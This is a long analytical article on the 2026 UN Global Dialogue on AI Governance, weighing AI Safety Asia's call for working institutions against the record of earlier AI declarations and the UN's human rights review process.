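# The call for governance architecture at the 2026 UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

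## What is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and New York will host the second on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue cannot make rules. Two ambassadors chair each session and write a summary of it.

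Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), from the NGO AI Safety Asia, asked the UN for working institutions instead of more statements of principle. Their essay, *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 29 June 2026, a week before the Dialogue's Geneva session. The Dialogue was then ten months old and had yet to hold a regular session.

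### The countries left out

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 experts from 33 countries. Later UN documents and speeches built on a count in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The experts checked which countries were party to each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The sample included the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Another 118 countries were party to none: 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one in Eastern Europe, and none in the Western group.

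The 118 countries did have some shared commitments on AI. The experts left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which that agency's whole membership adopted, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Most of the seven initiatives they counted came from groups that choose their own members, such as the G7 and the G20. The 118 countries had no place in these smaller groups, where the richer countries were working out their own commitments.

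The Advisory Body placed these countries mainly in the "global South". Bąk and colleagues instead write of the "global majority", meaning the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, where most of humanity lives. Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, an author on school leadership, brought the term into wide use. In the Missions Publiques interview *Let's tap into overlooked or underestimated knowledge from the Global majority*, she calls it "simply a collective term". It began as a name for people, an alternative to British labels such as "ethnic minority". The Independent puts people of African, Asian, Indigenous or Latin ancestry at about 85 per cent of the world's population, so the word "minority" fits them only within a few countries.

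People who prefer "Global Majority" also object to the older term, "Global South". The grouping it describes began to take shape at a 1955 conference of non-aligned countries in Indonesia. The World Economic Forum's *What's in a name?* (2023) expresses discomfort at lumping most of humanity into a "nebulous catch-all". The term is also geographically inaccurate, since India and China lie entirely north of the equator. *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, adds that the label can reinforce a habit of treating American and European AI rules as the gold standard. But the brief also warns against replacing it with another broad term that may carry the same stereotypes, and recommends naming particular regions, countries and communities. That warning applies to "Global Majority" as well, since Japan is in Asia but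 was party to all seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's sample.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The Advisory Body's press release of 19 September 2024 lists its seven recommendations: an international scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build AI capacity in developing countries, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The experts wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. They also wanted governments to use it to voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

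Three days later, on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. In it, states committed to creating the panel and the dialogue but left the details to a later negotiation. According to ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, they also scheduled a high-level review of the whole Compact for the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

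Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiation on the details. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, a first draft on 19 March and a fifth reading by 12 May. A third revision followed on 24 June. It explicitly limited the text to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly adopted the resolution in August without a vote.

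The UN's record of that meeting suggests a compromise in which each side got some of the language it wanted. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should take this as giving up its priorities, above all capacity-building, which means developing the people, institutions and tools a country needs to use, assess and regulate AI. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the presence of non-governmental participants.

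The General Assembly's resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for less than the Advisory Body proposed. The Dialogue meets once a year, for at most two days, alongside another UN event. Incident reporting was dropped. The Advisory Body had proposed quarterly research digests and special reports on new risks, but the panel's mandate is for one annual report, plus thematic briefs if it chooses. The Secretariat must support the work within existing resources, and the Assembly may decide at the 2027 review whether and how the arrangement continues.

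### Who runs it and what it covers

Each Dialogue has two co-chairs, whom the President of the General Assembly appoints. One comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs choose the main topics and draft the summary. For 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) interpret the choice of two small countries as an attempt to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums.

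A joint secretariat of four members organises the Dialogue: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies; and the Secretary-General's executive office. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work for the Geneva meeting.

The resolution contains seven themes, which the co-chairs grouped into four clusters. The UN's page for the meeting matches the clusters to the themes as follows.

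| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open AI models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems; interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches |
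| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

"Interoperability" here means that different countries' rules can work alongside each other, so that a company or regulator does not have to start over in each country. Tammsaar told reporters at a briefing that human rights got its own cluster after stakeholders asked for one (Digital Watch, *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*).

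The co-chairs' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* schedules only one two-hour session for each of the four clusters. The sessions run two at a time, so a country that sends one delegate can follow only two of them. AI safety shares a session with interoperability. Much of the remaining programme is for statements by ministers and heads of delegation, and for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plenary that gathers the main messages of the two days. The plan also sets aside part of the second morning for a discussion of AI governance efforts elsewhere.

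In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke places the Dialogue in a growing line of international AI summits, including those in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, doubted whether all this activity was producing anything coherent. UN officials answered such doubts by saying the Dialogue would complement existing efforts and not try to centralise them.

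### A meeting without negotiation

The Dialogue ends in a Co-Chairs' Summary, an account of the discussion that the two chairs write themselves and that no government has to approve. UN conferences often end instead in a text that delegations negotiate line by line, such as the Global Digital Compact.

The UN presents this as a deliberate choice. Its *FAQ* on the Dialogue says a summary lets every country take part on an equal footing, "without the constraints that formal negotiation would impose". The aim is for shared understanding to grow from one session to the next and inform concrete decisions over time.

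There are good reasons not to negotiate the summary. Line-by-line bargaining favours states with enough diplomats and lawyers to follow every paragraph, and when a text needs consensus, one determined objector can stall it or remove its substance. Two days would hardly be enough time for it anyway. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, notes that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight. Because governments have not agreed to the text, they can ignore any passage they dislike, and other governments cannot hold them to it.

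The Dialogue can still influence the agenda. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* compares it to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that also takes no decisions. The think tank hopes the Dialogue will lead to non-binding norms and has some hope of resolutions too, but the Dialogue's mandate does not let it pass resolutions, so the General Assembly would have to. The founding resolution does give states one opening to reach agreement. It requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, unlike those in Geneva, to hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which then go into the 2027 review of the Compact.

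### The Scientific Panel

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and present an annual report at the Dialogue. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Scientific Panel can describe a danger and the evidence on possible responses but does not tell governments which to adopt. The Advisory Body had in mind the link between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, and the UN climate conferences, where states negotiate. The Scientific Panel has a similar role to the climate panel, but the Dialogue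 is less like the climate conferences because its delegates do not negotiate.

Guterres opened the call for candidates for the Panel on 25 September 2025, at the Dialogue's ceremonial launch in New York. He told the High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting there that the future Panel would be the world's "early-warning system and evidence engine" for AI. More than 2,600 people became candidates. Guterres put forward 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later.

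The United States had let the resolution through in August without requesting a vote, but it requested one on the list of Panel members. It objected to both the Panel and the Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine complained that the expert nominated by Russia had close ties to Russian state institutions. The majority was large, but the home country of many leading AI companies had opposed both new bodies five months before the Geneva meeting. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

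### The months before Geneva

Consultations began in January 2026, some by theme, some by region and some online. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) held the African consultation in partnership with its counterpart for Western Asia, during a regional forum on science and technology. UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* lists speakers including a deputy minister from Sierra Leone, an official from Egypt's communications ministry, a development banker and the founder of a South African coding organisation. López and Tammsaar joined by video. The main outcome was an Addis Ababa Declaration.

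Anyone could also write in until 30 April, and the UN received 1,532 submissions. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. They add that it was unclear how far the suggestions would shape the process. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. It also reports a consensus that the process should continue after July, based on more than 500 submissions that called for this, about a third of the total.

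The founding resolution left travel support for participants from developing countries to voluntary donors. The UN lists four contributors to the first session, in Geneva: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

The Scientific Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, two days after Bąk and colleagues published their essay and five days before the Dialogue opened.

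## What does the essay argue, and is it fair to declarations?

All three authors work for AI Safety Asia, a non-profit started in 2024 that brings officials and experts together, does research and trains people who work on AI policy. It began in Southeast Asia and has since spread further. AI Safety Asia (2026) reports that it has engaged more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries.

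Michael L. Bąk, who lives in Bangkok, heads its policy work. He previously worked for Facebook, the UN and the US Agency for International Development, according to Tech Policy Press' *Michael L. Bąk*. Supheakmungkol Sarin, a co-founder, grew up in Cambodia after the genocide and later worked at Google on technology for 35 languages with few digital resources. He also served as an expert to members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the Dialogue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supheakmungkol Sarin*. Adrian Mak is a lawyer and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Adrian Mak*, also an arbitrator and mediator.

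The organisation's funders include Luminate, a philanthropic foundation. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* records a twelve-month commitment of US$110,000 in 2025, made through the foundation of that name. Before India's AI summit in February 2026, AI Safety Asia also asked for US$60,000 on the funding platform Manifund. It wanted to hold a session with ministers on how governments should handle a cross-border AI crisis, followed by two or three private calls with interested governments and then a short memo. It aimed to have three or four proposals under development with governments or institutions, at least one of them backed by a senior decision-maker. Possible next steps included "working groups with named leads". Four months after the summit, Bąk and colleagues asked the UN for something similar on a much larger scale.

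AI Safety Asia, the three authors' organisation, could benefit if the UN accepted their call for more policy observatories and more training for officials. It already runs an observatory for Southeast Asia, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Policy Lab*, and in its request on Manifund it offered its services as a "growing capacity-builder and implementation partner". NGOs often recommend the kind of work they do, and the authors' experience of that work is also a reason to listen to them, but they have an interest in the outcome.

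### From unequal influence to four demands

Bąk and colleagues begin by arguing that a small number of wealthy countries, powerful companies and well-funded research institutions shape the rules for AI. A year earlier, colleagues of theirs had named the countries in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint report with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They listed the United States, China and Europe, and attributed their lead to their concentration of computing power, talent and finance. China doesn't fit easily into the essay's contrast between a few "Northern jurisdictions" and everyone else, because it belongs to the Global Majority on most definitions but is also one of the countries where companies build the most capable AI.

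The second step in the argument is that, in much of Asia and the Pacific, AI products arrive before a country has the regulators, technical tests and civic groups it needs to assess them. Officials there are busy keeping up with foreign technology and have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. Bąk and colleagues give no figures for this, but Chua and colleagues found related problems across Southeast Asia, including poor data, weak cybersecurity and too little capacity. They drew on six roundtables with experts and officials between September 2024 and March 2025, so their findings are informed opinion and do not measure how far behind each country is.

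The third step in the argument turns to the UN, the only forum where every member state has an equal seat and where civil society and affected communities can also press their case. Oweke describes the same reasoning in other fields. Developing countries have pursued a UN convention on international tax and a UN platform for indebted countries because they had little influence over the existing arrangements. With AI, they hope to get involved before they depend on technology and rules that others made.

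From these steps the three authors conclude that the Dialogue is worth having but will succeed only if it leaves working institutions behind. The step from the UN's membership to its ability to build things is the weak one. An equal seat makes a decision more legitimate. It does not supply money, technical staff or access to a company's models, and the countries with the least influence over AI are often short of all of these. The essay's four demands are partly an attempt to fill that gap:

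1. **Follow-through.** The Geneva session should end with a short list of workstreams (tasks that continue between meetings), regionally balanced stewards responsible for them, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. The authors suggest drawing on the Universal Periodic Review, in which states review each UN member's human rights record in turn.
2. **Capacity-building as the foundation.** Countries need trained regulators, judges, auditors and other specialists, along with practical tools such as tests in local languages. A country that cannot detect a harmful AI system is a problem for other countries as well.
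3. **Global Majority expertise as governance knowledge.** People who experience harm from AI, and researchers who work in their languages, should help to define the risks from the start. At present they often get to comment only once others have drafted the options.
4. **Space for catastrophic and existential risk.** The Dialogue should have a standing workstream on the risk of very large-scale harm, including human extinction. Its members should come from all regions and be able to commission independent technical assessments.

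The last demand reflects work that AI Safety Asia was already doing. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025), AI Safety Asia models scenarios for Southeast Asia such as an AI arms race, widespread job automation or an accident with a system that does not do what its makers intended. Leaders then write plans for these scenarios in workshops.

Because everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity, Bąk and colleagues also set a harder test for the Geneva Dialogue. It should produce institutions that give people reason to believe that promise, and the people AI affects most should help design those institutions. A well-run process designed by a few rich governments would fail this test, as would an inclusive meeting with no follow-up.

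The essay is less clear about when to apply the test. Under the first demand, the workstreams and stewards should exist by the end of the first session, which anyone could check on 7 July. But the authors close by saying that the Dialogue's value lies in what people build afterwards, which could take years. They also don't say how much of a role in the design would be enough. They would presumably not count the written submissions the UN collected before the meeting, since they want to know whether people's knowledge "actually shaped the conclusions".

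### Who would pay, appoint and authorise?

Bąk and colleagues never define "architecture", and others have used the word differently. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023), a brief from United Nations University, described an architecture of ethical, legal and technical norms. Bąk and colleagues think the world already has principles. They use "architecture" for procedures at the UN, such as workstreams and reporting, and also for people and tools inside each country, such as auditors and testing software. Building these takes very different resources, since a committee in Geneva needs a mandate and a few staff, while a working regulator needs a law, a budget and years of recruitment.

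Their own organisation, AI Safety Asia, had put the problem differently in March. It wrote that AI governance lacked working channels between the people who evaluate AI systems, rather than diplomatic architecture in principle. It argued that regulators who have tested a model together are more likely to trust each other and to call each other in a crisis. Agencies can set up these channels among themselves without a UN vote.

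The essay includes no budget or source of funding. The UN General Assembly has no new UN money for the Dialogue, so it encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute voluntarily and in public. This makes the fourth demand difficult, because the companies that could most easily pay for technical assessments of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are the ones that make those models. The three authors want to stop private interests from dominating that discussion. Publishing each contribution would help outsiders notice a conflict of interest, but it would not replace any money the UN turned down.

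Another gap is that nobody has the job of appointing stewards to work between sessions, although the President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs. Bąk and colleagues want stewards from different regions but do not say whether these should be governments or individuals. A government has staff and some diplomatic weight but also has national interests to protect, while an independent expert can be more candid but has no ministry to do the work.

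The essay does not discuss the legal route either, although diplomats had argued over a related question in 2025. Under a draft that the United Nations (2025) published that June, two facilitators would have led consultations on a resolution on AI governance, which the General Assembly would have adopted before the review of the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators removed this plan from the next version, dated 17 July, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports. In the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 session will instead hold consultations on "common understandings". Anyone who wants the Dialogue to have more powers therefore has to explain why governments would now change their minds about a firmer route that they recently considered and dropped.

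The review is their next obvious chance. Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028 and thinks governments could use it to add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or start work on an international legal instrument. They could also decide that the new bodies are ineffective and end the UN's AI mandate.

The essay leaves open what happens if powerful states refuse. It does not name any government, even though the United States had already opposed both the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. A US refusal would hurt some of the proposals much more than others. Training judges in Southeast Asia requires no consent from Washington, but an independent assessment of a frontier model may require the cooperation of the company that built it, and many of the leading companies are American. The essay would be stronger if it separated the work that willing countries can start alone from the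 work that depends on the countries where the companies are based.

### Which declaration does the title mean?

Governments were never going to negotiate a declaration at the Geneva Dialogue, only give speeches, and nothing in the body of the essay suggests that its authors thought otherwise. The essay opens with a diplomat who will say in a speech in Geneva that AI must benefit all of humanity, and goes on to criticise forums that negotiate minimal consensus language and leave "each country to interpret it alone". The title works better as a complaint about governments' habit of agreeing on principles at one meeting and then agreeing on them again at the next.

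The word "another" implies that the UN has issued such declarations before, but its main texts on AI have other names. UNESCO's is a recommendation, the 2024 agreement is a compact, and the General Assembly passes resolutions. The best-known AI declaration came from outside the UN, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The names matter little here, because all these texts are non-binding statements of what governments believe or intend. The title's claim depends on whether anything came of them.

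### The record since 2021

The Bletchley Declaration is the usual example of a text that produced institutions. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, backed it. Most of the commitments in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) are general ones to cooperate and to understand the risks better. Two more concrete commitments are to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI and to meet again in 2024.

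The declaration does not mention AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, though people often credit it with the first ones. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, the week before the summit, as The Tribune reported in *World's 1st AI Safety Institute to be set up in UK*. The institute made an existing taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The summit, which Britain hosted, then gave the institute partners and publicity.

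The link to the international scientific report on AI safety is much clearer. On the summit's second day, the countries present agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) presents this as part of the commitment in the declaration. According to the same document, Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work and would provide the secretariat, and the participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The report would come out before the next summit, summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

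The report became a series, and Bengio was still its chair in February 2026, when AI Safety Asia co-hosted a launch reception in India for the latest edition. The arrangement had a defined task, a named person in charge and a deadline, which is very close to what Bąk and colleagues ask for in their first demand. It also had a government that had offered to run it, which the essay leaves out.

The research network took longer to set up. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Six months later, in San Francisco, ten members launched a network of safety institutes, according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices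 on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Its first guidance on best practice came out in 2026. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to decide what a test is for, which benchmarks to choose, how to make results comparable and how to get the best performance out of a model. This technical work is useful, and an inexperienced regulator could learn from it, but it does not oblige any company to let anyone test its models.

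The network is also much narrower than the declaration. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the Philippines were at Bletchley but are not members. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America. Countries that could pay for a technical institute could join the practical work, while most of the others had only the declaration. This is good evidence for the essay's second condition, that it matters who designs an institution as well as whether one exists.

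UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has a much wider membership behind it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how experts wrote a first draft and consulted companies, researchers and civil society before governments negotiated the text. Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct the talks, but all of UNESCO's member states eventually adopted it. UNESCO has since produced a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which Chua and colleagues describe as a toolkit for countries to assess how prepared they are to develop and govern AI. Showing a government which laws and skills it lacks is a sensible place to start, but the government then has to find the people and the money itself.

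CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) records that the Global Digital Compact led to the Dialogue eleven months later. Like the other texts, the Compact is non-binding. Bąk and colleagues were therefore asking for more from an institution that exists because governments adopted a statement of shared intentions.

Two less familiar cases also count in favour of declarations because both led to further work, though the second shows how easily governments can leave. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI. Natorski reports that by the end of 2024 it had 58 endorsements, up from 47, and that the countries involved had set up three working groups to put it into practice. Also in 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Santiago, Chile, and created a working group to prepare a regional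 council on AI. A second summit, in Montevideo in 2024, adopted a roadmap, but the group had lost some support by then. Seventeen countries sent representatives, and Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean states, which had attended the first summit, did not.

Other texts have had much less effect. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on capacity-building, both without a vote. Each led to a "group of friends", an informal circle of interested governments, with around 70 participants for the American resolution and 80 for the Chinese one. Natorski cites a legal commentator who has doubts about the American resolution because it puts national policy first and lets a government opt out by pointing to its own strategy. Natorski concludes that AI cooperation around the UN has so far produced relatively few concrete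 results.

The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. More than 60 countries endorsed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to. According to Oweke, the summit did produce several funding pledges and investment deals. These show that governments and companies can act at a summit even when the UK, which hosted the first one, rejects the main text. Oweke calls the overall effects of the summit declarations and pledges "uneven and unclear at best".

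AI Safety Asia's own region has an example too. In March 2025, a roadmap for responsible AI was published to help governments in ASEAN, the organisation of Southeast Asian states, put principles into practice, with guidance up to 2030. When Chua and colleagues published their report that August, ASEAN had neither endorsed nor implemented the roadmap. It had stalled at the approval stage, though this may have been only a delay, since five months is a short time for a regional organisation.

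### When a text leads to an institution

In the cases that went furthest, somebody had a specific job. Bengio had to deliver a report, and the General Assembly had to settle the terms of two new bodies. These cases also had an organisation to do the work, such as the British government or UNESCO, and usually a date, such as the next summit. The weaker texts mostly left each government to carry out the principles in its own way, and no one had to report on whether it did.

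Money and existing plans may explain more of what follows a declaration than its wording does. Britain was going to have an AI safety institute with or without the Bletchley Declaration, and it could afford to run a secretariat for the international report. A government that already wants to build something will make sure the text mentions it, so it is hard to tell how much any declaration caused. The report is the most convincing case because it needed other countries' cooperation, which the summit secured. The British institute is the least convincing because it was announced before the declaration.

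It is harder to show that a declaration has replaced an institution. A declaration with no visible effect may simply have failed, and governments might have done nothing without it. To show replacement, one would need to find a practical proposal that governments gave up in return for softer words. The UN's own negotiations come close, since governments dropped the Advisory Body's idea of incident reporting and ended up with a yearly discussion. But that discussion is a weaker institution, not a declaration. The risk that Bąk and colleagues describe is real, but governments can use a meeting as an excuse just as well as a declaration.

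Institutions can also fail. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it grew to 29 members. By Natorski's account, it suffered from an uncertain budget, an unclear mandate and the dominance of France and Canada, and in 2024 its members tied it more closely to the OECD. The partnership had members and a structure, which are much of what the essay means by architecture, but its problems were with money, mandate and control, which the essay leaves open.

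The title is unfair to declarations in one important respect. Willing governments can form a working group on their own, but a permanent part of the UN needs a decision adopted by member states. The Co-Chairs' Summary is not such a decision and cannot give the Secretariat a new task or a budget. If the workstreams are to outlast the two ambassadors who chair a session, governments will probably have to agree on another UN text about AI, this time specifying the tasks, who will carry them out and how they will be funded.

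## Could the Dialogue run workstreams and report on progress?

Bąk and colleagues' first demand is follow-through, because they fear the Dialogue will otherwise be "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance". They ask for a few prioritised workstreams, named stewards from different regions, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. Each would help with a different weakness of yearly meetings.

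A short list of workstreams would force governments to choose among the founding resolution's seven themes. If all seven are equally urgent, nobody has a reason to start with any particular one. Stewards would provide continuity, because the Dialogue gets new co-chairs every year. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea for the New York session, so López and Tammsaar have no formal responsibility for what follows from Geneva. Regional balance would stop the countries with the most diplomats from filling every post.

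A reporting cycle would require someone to report back to everyone on what happened. The evidence route is for people outside government, who sent the UN most of the written submissions before Geneva. The UN says these submissions informed the agenda, but no rule required anyone to reply to them or explain what was left out.

Most of this is ordinary committee work. The reporting cycle is harder because governments would have to explain their actions in public. For that, the three authors write only that the Universal Periodic Review "could provide some inspiration".

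### How the Universal Periodic Review works

The Universal Periodic Review covers the human rights records of all 193 UN member states. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states in Geneva, runs it, and governments do the reviewing. The General Assembly called for the review when it created the Council in 2006, and the first countries went through it in 2008. Each country's turn comes about every five years and follows the same steps:

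1. The UN collects three documents. The government writes a national report of up to 20 pages. The UN human rights office compiles what UN committees, experts and agencies have found about the country. The same office also summarises submissions from NGOs, national human rights institutions and other stakeholders. These last two documents can each run to ten pages.
2. A delegation from the country meets other governments for three and a half hours. It presents its report and answers questions, and any UN member can make recommendations. NGOs may watch but not speak.
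3. Three governments, which the Council draws by lot, help UN staff to write up the session and list every recommendation.
4. The country under review decides which recommendations it accepts. It "notes" the others, which in practice usually means that it rejects them.
5. A few months later, the full Council spends about an hour on the result and adopts it. NGOs can speak at this stage.
6. The country has until its next review to carry out what it accepted. It may publish a progress report halfway through but does not have to.

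The summary of stakeholder submissions is the closest thing here to the evidence route that Bąk and colleagues want. It lets an NGO get its findings into an official UN document that every delegation receives, without its government's permission. But the summary is only ten pages long, which leaves little room for each group when dozens have written in. Only governments can make recommendations, so the NGO also has to persuade a diplomat to take up its point.

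### What countries do with the recommendations

Midway between reviews, UPR Info, a Geneva NGO that follows the process, asked governments, NGOs, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had been done about each recommendation. *Beyond Promises* (2014) reported that 48 per cent had led to at least some action. That is a respectable figure for a procedure with no power to compel anyone, but it includes partial steps and relies on reports from people with a stake in the answer. It also doesn't show how much the governments would have done anyway.

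Many recommendations are too vague to check. Other governments share about 140 minutes of each session, so when a hundred of them want to speak, each gets less than a minute and a half. A recommendation to "continue efforts" fits easily into that time. The country under review can accept it without changing what it does, and nobody can later show that the country failed to follow it.

Governments also criticize their strategic partners less harshly, but are more willing to accept criticism from them, as the political scientists Terman and Voeten found in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018). Both effects would probably appear in an AI review. A country that relies on another for chips, cloud services or aid has a reason to be polite about that country's AI companies, but when it does complain, the other country may be more willing to listen.

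### When a government stays away

Until recently, the strongest argument for the Universal Periodic Review was that every country took part. Israel missed its session in early 2013 but went through the review ten months later, according to NDTV's *US fails to appear for its mandatory UN human rights review*.

The United States has now missed two sessions scheduled for its fourth Universal Periodic Review. It announced in August 2025 that it would boycott the review, and it sent no delegation on 7 November. Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) records that the Council urged the United States to cooperate and moved the review to November 2026. The United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026, and the Council postponed the review until January.

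A State Department spokesperson said that the United States gives "no credibility" to the UN Human Rights Council, according to Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026). CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reports that the US government argued that taking part in the review would imply support for the Council. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that supports human rights defenders, calls the United States the first country to ignore its obligations under the review completely, in *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

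The Council does not hold a review without the country present, so the United States has avoided both the questions and the recommendations by staying away. The rules allow the Council to address "persistent non-cooperation" but set no penalty for it. Nicaragua did take part in its session but withdrew its cooperation before the Council could adopt the result, and the Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026).

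Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, thinks the American refusal could damage the credibility of the whole review, and other critics expect more governments to refuse too. An AI review would face this problem from the start, because the United States has also opposed the Dialogue. One remedy would be to review an absent government anyway, using the UN's compilation and the stakeholder summary. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked for something similar in the current dispute: an update on rights in the United States from the UN's human rights chief. Governments that value their own right to stay away might not agree to this rule.

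### An invented country's AI review

Marenia is an invented country of 20 million people with two main languages. Its welfare ministry uses an AI system from a foreign company to decide which households to investigate for fraud, and its hospitals use a chatbot from another company. Suppose the Dialogue had copied the human rights review and Marenia's turn came in 2028.

Marenia's national report describes a new AI strategy and a training course for 200 officials. It presents the fraud system as a way to save money. The UN's compilation adds that the data protection office has four inspectors, none of whom can test an AI model. In the stakeholder summary, a legal aid group reports that the fraud system flags speakers of the smaller language three times as often as other people.

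Eighty governments speak at the session. A trading partner recommends that Marenia continue its efforts to promote trustworthy AI, and a neighbouring country asks it to publish, by the end of 2029, a list of every AI system its ministries use. Marenia accepts both recommendations. A diplomat who has read the legal aid group's evidence proposes suspending the fraud system until independent auditors have tested it in both languages. Marenia only notes this recommendation, because suspending the system would break its contract with the company.

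The neighbour's recommendation turns out to be the most useful. Marenia publishes its list on time, and journalists learn from it that the police use a face recognition tool that no minister had mentioned. Under pressure from the press, the welfare ministry then tries to have the fraud system audited after all, but the company refuses to hand over the data, citing trade secrets. No government could have addressed a recommendation to the company. Governments could at most raise the matter with its home country when that country's turn came, if it took part.

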